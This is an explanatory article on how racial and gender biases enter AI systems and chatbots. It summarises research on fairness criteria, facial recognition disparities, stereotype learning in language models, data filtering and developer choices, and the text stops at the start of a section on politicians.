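# How human racial and gender biases are built into AI systems and reinforced through the use of chatbots

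## What algorithmic bias is and how a chatbot is built

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently, in a way that people judge unfair or inaccurate. Researchers have studied it in software that sorts job applications, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, or matches faces to police photographs, and more recently in chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing. Racial and gender biases can come from the people who wrote the text, the developers who chose which text to use, or the people who rated the model's answers during training. The chatbot's answers can then pass these biases on to users.

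*Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, applies the term to performance or outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". This definition is broad enough that two people can agree that a chatbot is biased and have quite different faults in mind.

### Three faults with one name

One fault is an inaccurate picture of a group. Suppose a fifth of a country's engineers are women, but a chatbot that writes a hundred short stories about engineers makes the engineer a woman in only two. The stories misrepresent the profession, even though nobody has lost a job or a loan. Whether a chatbot's stories count as biased depends on the standard used to judge them. If the engineer were a woman in twenty of the stories, they would match the workforce, but some critics would still object that the workforce itself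 reflects past exclusion.

A separate complaint is that a system gives different answers to two people who are alike in every relevant respect. Computer scientists have a formal standard for this, counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's race or gender been different and all other relevant facts unchanged. Researchers look for violations with audit studies, in which they send a system requests that are identical except for a cue such as a name, a gender or a dialect. A chatbot could pass every such test on job applications and still write the lopsided stories about engineers.

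Another form of bias is unequal quality of service, where a system works less well for some people than for others. Speech software can make more errors with one accent without containing any stereotype about its speakers. Training the software on more recordings of that accent may well fix the problem, whereas training a chatbot on more text will do little to remove a stereotype if the added text repeats it.

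### Where bias comes from

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed classifying bias by its origin, and researchers still use their categories. One category, preexisting bias, comes from social institutions and practices and exists before anyone writes code. For example, a British program from the 1980s was designed to automate the British Nationality Act of 1981, under which a woman was the mother of all her children but a man was the father only of his legitimate ones. Because the program applied the law correctly, it also treated mothers and fathers unequally.

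Technical bias arises from engineering constraints and choices, and it can occur even when no one involved is prejudiced. Developers usually train a model by reducing a single total of its errors, which often counts every error equally. If a group supplies 2 per cent of the examples, errors on those examples add little to the total, so a developer who watches only the total can miss a serious failure for that group.

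Emergent bias appears once a system is in use. For example, an employer might use a job applicant screening tool that works tolerably in one country in another country where long career breaks for childcare are common. The tool would then mark down mothers, although nobody had changed it.

### When a difference between groups is unfair

A gap between two groups is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unfairness. In an invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 from group A and 30 from group B can do the work. A screening tool accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones in both groups, so it accepts 56 people from group A and 38 from group B.

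| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and accepted | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 8 | 14 |
| All accepted, out of 100 | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are 56 per cent for group A and 38 per cent for group B. If the employer insists on equal selection rates and accepts 56 people from group B too, at least 26 of that group's 70 unqualified applicants must get in, because only 30 people in it are qualified. The error rates are then no longer equal, since at least 37 per cent of unqualified applicants in group B are accepted, compared with 20 per cent in group A.

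The conflict is general. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), *t* the share of qualified people the tool accepts, and *f* the share of unqualified people it accepts. The selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If both groups have the same *t* and *f*, their selection rates differ by (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*), which in this example is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The difference is zero only when the base rates are equal, or when *t* equals *f* and the tool does not distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

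The last row of the table refers to another criterion and to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending when officials decide on bail, sentences and parole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* dates the modern debate to this dispute. Race is not among the tool's inputs, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another measure it treated the groups alike, since a Black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect tool can give scores the same meaning in both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for each.

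Arithmetic cannot determine which criterion should give way. Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that fairness requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Lazar and Stone, also discussed there, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably burdening the advantaged one. The base rates may also be wrong, because somebody had to decide who counted as "qualified." If past managers underrated group B, the figure of 30 is too low. A tool with equal error rates, measured against those managers' labels, would then pass the test while reproducing their prejudice, so equal error rates are no more conclusive than unequal ones.

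Most of this theory concerns systems that hand out benefits and burdens, such as a chatbot that ranks CVs. A chatbot that writes a story or explains an illness has no acceptance rate, so researchers have to compare what it writes or how well it serves different people.

### Gender Shades and its successors

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known measurement of unequal service, predates ChatGPT. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one existing test collection and 86.2 per cent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale,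 and the two researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the bottom row could not have predicted the results in the top row. Separate figures for sex and for skin type would not have been enough either, because Face++ made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on any other group but still failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

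Poor photographs could have explained some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, but the result does not show what caused it. The companies did not disclose their training data, the images from which their products had learned. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be correlated with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were scarce in that data.

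*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses sex from a face, although people often cite it as a finding about face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Later findings on face recognition are mixed. In 2019 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that false matches between different people varied across groups far more than missed matches did. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on photography, such as underexposure of dark skin. False matches vary even among good pictures, which can happen when a group is under-represented in the training images. Group disparities persisted in NIST's latest results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

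The facial recognition algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database can produce far more false matches for some racial groups than for others. The government published a *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the algorithm. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at one of the lower accuracy settings, the false match rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. Gaps this large are avoidable, since a newer algorithm from the company Idemia produced no false matches for any group across a range of settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

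More accurate software does not help if its users prefer a less accurate version. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Days later, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and required further enquiries. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, the uneven false matches are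 a technical bias, and an investigator who treats a match as proof adds an emergent bias.

### How a chatbot is built

A face classifier does one narrow job. A chatbot answers almost anything, and more people make more decisions on the way to it.

Developers begin by collecting web pages, books, computer code and other text. They decide which sites and languages to include and what to throw away. Even a filter against offensive material can be biased. Some developers discard any page that contains a word from a blocklist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research in which this method disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups, including the language LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health.

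Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the model has learned statistical patterns in how people write, including how they write about women, men and racial groups. Developers choose how much weight each source gets, how large the model is and which tests they use to judge whether training is going well. An average score on those tests can hide poor performance on a particular group, as it did in *Gender Shades*.

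After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, and raters paid by the developer choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns from these choices to score new answers, and its scores guide the rest of the training. Developers may also write rules for the assistant to follow. Someone has to choose the raters, write their guidelines, decide how to handle their disagreements, and decide which remarks about race or gender count as offensive, as fair comment or as plain fact.

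The business that deploys the finished model usually adds its own instructions, which users do not normally see. These set the assistant's role and tone and rule out some topics. They can matter as much as anything in training. For example, a recruitment firm that uses a model to rank applicants decides what "a good fit" means and whether to give the model the applicants' names.

Users phrase the questions, often revealing their own gender or background, and decide whether to check the answers or act on them. Developers may use some of users' conversations and ratings for further training.

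Birhane criticises the slogan "bias in, bias out" for blaming only the data. The list of stages supports this criticism, because two companies could start from the same text and still build assistants that treat the same applicant differently.

AI systems learn from text that people write, images they label and answers they rate. This data can�carry people's stereotypes, which are generalised beliefs about a group applied to its members regardless of their individual traits. Developers select and weight the data and choose what to reward and forbid, and the resulting model may keep those stereotypes, soften them or exaggerate them. Users may adopt the model's answers in their own judgements about other people. Those judgements and the model's output can then enter the data for later models, creating a feedback loop, in which a system changes the people or data that later shape it.

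## How stereotypes pass from training data into a model

A language model picks up stereotypes in the same way that it picks up grammar, by learning which words tend to follow which. Suppose a text collection contains the phrase "the engineer said that" 100 times, followed by "he" 80 times and by "she" 20 times. Pretraining penalises the model for giving too little probability to the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives "he" the probability *q* and "she" the rest, its average penalty over the 100 cases is

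−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

This is smallest at *q* = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. It would be 0.69 for a model that gave each pronoun a probability of 0.5, and 0.93 for one that gave "he" 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whether they reflect a rule of grammar, the make-up of a profession or the prejudice of the people who wrote about it.

The 80 to 20 split matters most when the text doesn't indicate the engineer's gender. If an earlier sentence called the engineer Maria, a good model gives "she" nearly all the probability. A request for a story about an engineer contains no such clue, so the model relies on the association.

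Associations also spread to words that are rare in the training data, because a model represents words used in similar contexts in similar ways. If "hydrologist" appears in the same kinds of sentence as "engineer" and "geologist", the model will predict similar pronouns after it, even if the data hardly ever mentions a hydrologist's gender.

### How a majority becomes a rule

A trained model produces probabilities, and the people who run it decide how to turn them into words. One method, sampling, draws the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities. Over many stories, sampling from the example model makes about 80 of every 100 engineers "he" and 20 "she". Another method always picks the most likely word, so it makes every engineer "he", and it would do so even if the split in the text were 51 to 49.

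A setting called temperature places most chatbots somewhere between the two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 80 to 20. At 0.7 it becomes 88 to 12, and at 0.5 it becomes 94 to 6.

The principle applies to any system that must give a single answer, including image classifiers, which can exaggerate a slight bias in the labels people gave them. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a large language model, gives an idea of the scale. The developers had the model complete sentences of the form "The [occupation] was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. Male words were more likely for 78 per cent of 323 occupations. A program that always chose the more likely word would have made the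 worker a man in about 252 of those occupations, even where the difference in probability was slight.

In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that the method a model uses to choose words can change who appears in its stories. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66 per cent probability that the main character of a story about a manager would be a woman, but with its default settings it wrote a woman in only 21 per cent of the stories.

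Two effects contributed to this result. LLaDA proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability. If it proposes "she" where "he" was more likely, it will probably discard the proposal and draw again later. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the majority option by about 2.3, enough to reduce a 40 per cent option to 22 per cent. On its own, this effect would have produced more women managers, since women were the majority option. The other effect comes from filling in the most certain words first, which tended to create a context that suited a man before any pronoun appeared. For occupations where the model was evenly split, stories begun in this order and finished in random order had a male main character 69 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for stories written entirely in random order.

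The evidence is less striking for ordinary chatbots, which write from left to right. When Che and colleagues made Qwen, one such model, always choose the most likely word, the share of women in its stories rose only from 78.6 to 81.7 per cent. But a model that always chooses the most likely word writes the same story every time it gets the same prompt, so for each prompt the main character is always a woman or never one. Some occupations could therefore become all female and others all male while the overall share barely changes.

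### Early evidence from word embeddings

Researchers documented these associations in word embeddings years before chatbots. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. A program adjusts the numbers until words with similar neighbours in text have similar lists. Each list can be treated as a position in space, where the distance between two words indicates how closely they are associated in the text.

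The 2016 paper *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on word embeddings learned from news articles produced the analogy in its title. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in *Science* that embeddings learned from web text reproduced biases that psychologists had measured in people. For instance, names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were.

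These studies established that word statistics alone can carry a stereotype, but they showed less about how the stereotype would affect a system's behaviour. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) note in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that bias measured inside a model may correlate only weakly with the model's behaviour on actual tasks.

### When the bias appears during training

It is hard to tell from a finished model when it acquired a bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish their checkpoints. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the Pythia models had a billion or fewer.

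The main tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, where one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. An example is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. The table tracks the smallest OLMo 2 model on CrowS-Pairs, a test of this kind with 1,677 pairs. The last column shows language ability, measured as the typical probability the model gives the correct final word of a passage.

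| Stage of training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Correct final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 0.00 |
| 10,000 steps | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 0.07 |
| 130,000 steps | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 0.15 |
| End of pretraining (1.9 million steps) | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 0.21 |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 0.16 |

An untrained model has learned nothing about any group, so its score's departures from 50 per cent must come from accidents of wording in the test. The change in the score during training is therefore more informative than its distance from 50 per cent. Most of that change happened in the first 130,000 steps, just under 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary text. Across the checkpoints of the main pretraining run, the overall bias score and the language score correlated at 0.90.

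That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything a model learns early will rise along with its language ability. Yahia and colleagues also ran a more specific test, comparing each model's preferences with word counts from samples of its own pretraining text. They used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. If "Italy" and "lazy" appear within 40 words of each other twice as often as chance predicts, the value is log₂ 2, or 1. If "Italy" and "diligent" appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, the value is 0, so the text favours "lazy" by 1.

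The researchers calculated this difference for each pair of sentences and checked whether the model had a preference in the same direction, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency. An untrained model showed no relationship. From training step 2,000 onwards, the relationship was positive and statistically significant in both model families and on both sets of sentence pairs. At that point the small OLMo 2 model still gave the correct final word of a passage a probability of about 0.001, so it had begun to learn the associations in its training text well before it could write competently.

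Word counts and preferences could still be correlated for some other reason, since nobody removed the stereotyped sentences and retrained the model. The closest experiment compared 25 models with the same design but different mixtures of training text. All 25 favoured the stereotyped sentences on both tests, with scores from 52.0 to 59.8 per cent on one and from 59.4 to 63.7 per cent on the other. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. The choice of sources and text filters affects the scores, but the effects are hard to predict.

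Post-training changed little. The small OLMo 2 model had the same overall score after post-training as at the end of pretraining, though its race score fell by 16 pairs out of 508. Yahia and colleagues then looked inside three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen and Llama families. They scrambled each model's internal representation of the group word, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored one part of the model's activity at a time to see where the preference returned, and found much the same places before and after post-training. Activity copied from the model before post-training restored the preference in the later model almost as well as the later model's own activity did, which suggests that post-training had left the underlying associations in place.

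These findings concern the probability that models assign to ready-made sentences. A chatbot may give an even-handed answer while still assigning a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. The researchers tried a question-and-answer test, but the smaller models tended to choose particular answer letters whatever the question, so the results were hard to interpret. They tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the leading chatbots are far larger.

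### From training text to written answers

Thaler and colleagues studied the writing of an earlier OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, and Dolma, the public text collection it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. They then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million short texts about people in those jobs.

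In the training text, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker was the most female, at 85 per cent. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split. In the output of the base model, which had only been pretrained, the average distance was 35 points, and women were rarer in most jobs than in the training text. This is bias amplification, in which a model's output is more biased than its data. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers discarded any output that mentioned both genders but counted every gendered word in the training text.

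After full post-training, the model wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. Compared with the training text, the share of women was 51 percentage points higher in architecture and engineering but only 10 points higher in construction. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) also found that post-training made models describe workers as women more often across occupations, while the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

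These findings agree with those of Yahia and colleagues. Post-training can change how many women appear in a chatbot's answers without changing which jobs the model associates most strongly with men. Counting women across all jobs would then suggest that the bias had gone, or even reversed, but comparing builders with nurses would still reveal it.

In the tests by Thaler and colleagues, the sampling settings and the choice of prompt together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the share of women. All the settings involved some randomness, so the tests do not show what happens when a model always picks the most likely word.

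### A stereotype checked against the census

Many stereotypes are hard to check for accuracy because they concern qualities, such as competence or warmth, that have no agreed measure. Age is easier to measure, so *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses it to compare online content with official statistics. Women look younger than men in online content, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and working men.

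The researchers analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For the largest part of the collection, they searched Google for 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour", and took the top 100 images for each. They hired 6,392 people to judge the gender and age group of the faces, with three judging each face. Women appeared younger than men both in ordinary searches and in searches that specified a gender, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor".

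The judges may have guessed lower ages for women, so the researchers also used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. This gave them ages that did not depend on anyone's impression of a face. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google's images, although celebrities are not typical workers.

The comparison with the census is by broad industry because the census figures do not give age by gender for individual occupations. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to occupations and grouped them into five industries. In sales, in services, and in production and transport, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed the men as older. In management, the images exaggerated the age gap. The images therefore reversed the age difference in three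 of the five industries, which could not happen if they accurately reflected the workforce.

The same association appeared in text. The researchers examined nine language models, from early word embeddings to GPT-4, focusing on GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model whose internal numbers are public. They placed each category on a scale from female to male and another from young to old, according to its distance from sentences such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy". Across the 3,495 categories, the two scales had a correlation of 0.87, meaning that the more strongly the model associated a role with men, the more strongly it tended to associate that role with older age. In the US workforce, however, the share of women in an occupation had no significant correlation with the median age of its workers in any year from 2011 to 2023.

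To test whether a chatbot would reproduce the association, the researchers had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Most of the prompts named the applicant, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the prompt gave no name and ChatGPT chose the applicant's gender, the men were again older, by 1.3 years.

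ChatGPT then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and older men scored highest, but among young applicants, women scored above men. Men's scores rose with age by 0.04 points per year more than women's, or a little over one point across 30 years. This difference is small, but it could affect a ranking in which most applicants score in the nineties.

The test provides limited evidence about hiring for two reasons. ChatGPT scored résumés it had written itself, with invented ages and careers, whereas real applicants supply their own. The version tested was also GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The online content and ChatGPT's output share the same distortion, but the researchers could not trace one to the other and left the causes to future research.

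In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether online images affect how old people think workers are. Each person in a representative sample of 459 Americans estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations after using Google's image search. One group searched for and uploaded a picture of someone in each occupation before estimating, while the control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an average age 5.5 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Compared with the control group's estimates, estimates were 1.75 years lower after people uploaded a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after they uploaded a picture of a man.

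The researchers randomly assigned participants to search for occupations or for apples, but participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of librarians as young women might have picked a young woman. The researchers partly addressed this by examining beliefs in the control group, where people who thought of a job as mostly female guessed an age 2.15 years lower than those who thought of it as mostly male. The gap was 0.84 years wider among people who had uploaded pictures, which suggests that the pictures strengthened an existing belief.

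### Do models only mirror reality?

Some psychologists argue that widespread stereotypes persist because they are broadly accurate. A similar argument can be made against research on biased models. If most engineers are men, the argument goes, a model that usually writes "he" for an engineer has learned a fact, and critics should complain about society instead.

Some evidence supports this. *FinGPT* (2023) introduced a family of Finnish language models and tested the largest with sentences that began "The name of the [occupation] was". The mix of male and female names in its completions broadly matched Finland's labour statistics. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) found that GPT-2 reflected the real mix of genders and ethnic groups within occupations. The two main diffusion models that Che and colleagues studied also ranked occupations by share of women in roughly the right order, with correlations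 of 0.80 and 0.76 between the probability of a woman and the actual share.

A model can rank occupations correctly by their share of women and still get the shares wrong. If it halved the share of women in every occupation, the ranking would stay the same. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* also found that GPT-2 placed women in a narrower range of jobs than they hold in the US workforce. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar distortion in later models. Given a sentence with the pronoun "she", they chose stereotypically female occupations more often than labour statistics would predict, and stereotypically male ones less often.

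The error is often in the training text itself, and a model that reproduced such text perfectly would still misrepresent the world. Thaler and colleagues found that, for most occupations, women were scarcer in the Dolma text collection than in the US workforce. Such a gap is expected because writers do not mention people in proportion to their numbers. One famous male chief executive can appear in more articles than thousands of female managers. Fewer than 18 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to research that Thaler and colleagues cite.

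The objection is therefore right about some occupations in some countries, but it is wrong about the share of women in many others and even about the direction of the age gap in several industries. Each claim that a stereotype is accurate has to be checked separately against statistics, and there are no suitable statistics for many stereotypes about race or character.

Even an accurate average is a poor guide to individuals. Suppose that 80 of 100 engineers are men and a chatbot has to refer to each engineer without knowing their gender. If it always writes "he", it makes 20 mistakes, all of them about women. If it randomly chooses "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time, it makes 32 mistakes on average, 16 about women and 16 about men. A developer who counts only total mistakes will prefer the first rule, which misgenders every woman. The chatbot could avoid the problem by writing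 "they" or by asking.

We can infer even less about a particular person from a small difference between averages. Suppose women in some field were 1.6 years younger than men on average, as in ChatGPT's résumés, and ages in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years. A randomly chosen woman would then be younger than a randomly chosen man only about 54 per cent of the time. Employers don't need to make such a guess anyway, because an applicant's work history shows how much experience she has.

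## How developers' choices and values shape a model

Training text does not fully determine what a chatbot writes. In tests by Thaler and colleagues, post-training reversed the balance of men and women in most occupations. The developers caused this reversal, but they may not have intended it.

The claim that developers build their values into AI can refer to deliberate rules, unexamined defaults or oversights. A developer may write a rule, such as an instruction to vary the ethnicity of people in pictures. Because the developer knows about the rule, they can defend it or drop it. More often, a developer relies on a default that nobody examined because it seemed natural. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a lone trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Adding "I'm from Iran" to the request produced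 a very similar tree. Presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that trees should look like this. Developers also overlook things, as when a team checks only a face classifier's total error rate.

An outsider who sees only the output can rarely tell whether a fault came from a rule the developer wrote or a default the developer hadn't noticed. The developer can delete a rule quickly, but fixing a default takes longer because the developer has to discover it first.

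### Choosing what to predict

One early choice developers make is what the model should predict. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients. It has no single measure of sickness, so the developer trains a model to predict medical costs, which are in the billing records. Suppose equally ill patients cost $10,000 a year in group A and $7,000 in group B, because people in group B see doctors less often. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone with predicted costs above $8,000, a perfectly accurate model will select these patients in group A and pass over the equally ill patients in group B. More data would not help, because the model already predicts costs correctly.

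Chatbots have a similar problem, because neither the word that somebody wrote next nor the answer that raters prefer need be true or fair.

### Deciding which text is good enough

Much of the web is boilerplate, computer code, pornography or abuse, which makes poor training text. Developers therefore use programs called quality filters to decide which pages to keep. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a filter to tell reference text from random web pages. The reference text included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The filter gave a page a higher score the more closely its wording resembled the reference text.

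Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and tested it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They matched each school to figures on local wealth, education and population, and found that the filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

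Each factor had a small effect when the researchers held the others constant. Doubling local home values raised the average score by about 1 percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 15 points between a school of 2,000 pupils in a fully urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60 per cent of adults have degrees, and a school of 250 pupils in a fully rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 10 per cent have degrees. Still, all the factors combined explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and the main analysis did not include race.

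Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality to test whether richer schools scored higher because they published better journalism. The scores instead reflected how closely a text resembled a certain kind of formal prose. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. In essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

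OpenAI chose Wikipedia and popular web pages as its filter's examples of good writing, without examining the preference this created for writing from certain neighbourhoods. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no selection can avoid such preferences, so developers should state and justify theirs. They did not train models with and without the filter, so the effect on a finished chatbot's stereotypes is unknown. It may be hard to predict, as Yahia and colleagues found with the effect of leaving out Reddit text.

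### Written rules and hidden instructions

A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that a finished model receives along with the user's messages. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes several layers of such instructions. The company that made the model sets rules that nobody else can override. A business that builds a product on the model adds its own, and the user's preferences have the lowest priority. A single answer about race or gender can therefore reflect the wishes of several parties, who may not know what the others wrote.

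A developer who gives a model even a bland instruction such as "be helpful" has to decide what counts as help when a user asks for a joke about women drivers. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential and can change them quickly.

Reading these instructions would show what a company intended, but not what the model does. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions. Some papers reported that instructions reduced bias or increased diversity in the output, while others reported that they introduced or amplified bias. Models also seem to follow values from their training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user supplies.

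### Biased programmers or biased data?

A popular explanation for biased AI is that most programmers are men and few are Black or Latino, so their blind spots end up in the code. Another is that the data is biased. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared the two explanations in a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly 80 per cent were students who did the task as a graded assignment in a university machine learning course, and the rest were more experienced freelancers.

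Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details like those on a job application. The researchers measured the programs' accuracy by comparing their predictions for 20,000 people with those people's real scores on a standardised test. They also included some people twice, changing only their gender, to measure unequal treatment.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One received realistically flawed training data, in which people tended to fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Another received a representative sample. The other two received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a plain guide to correcting unrepresentative samples. Within every group, the researchers randomly varied the rewards for good performance.

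Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with good data worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

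Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. VentureBeat misinterpreted the findings and had to correct its headline and article. The engineers' backgrounds did affect which mistakes they made. Two men's errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

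A mixed team gains more from averaging its programs' predictions when their errors are less correlated. If two programs' errors each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the error of the averaged prediction has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, averaging removes 10 per cent of the variance, and with one of 0.4 it removes 30 per cent. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, so if both programs underestimate women by five points, their average does too.

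The experiment therefore suggests that combining the work of different people can make predictions more accurate, but that hiring a woman does not by itself make the code fairer to women. The evidence is limited for some groups, since only about 5 per cent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino. The experiment also left out the stages where a colleague's background might matter most. Biased data often results from someone's choices, but here the researchers chose the data and the prediction target, so no engineer could object that a group was missing or that the question was wrong.

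### How different companies' models describe politicians

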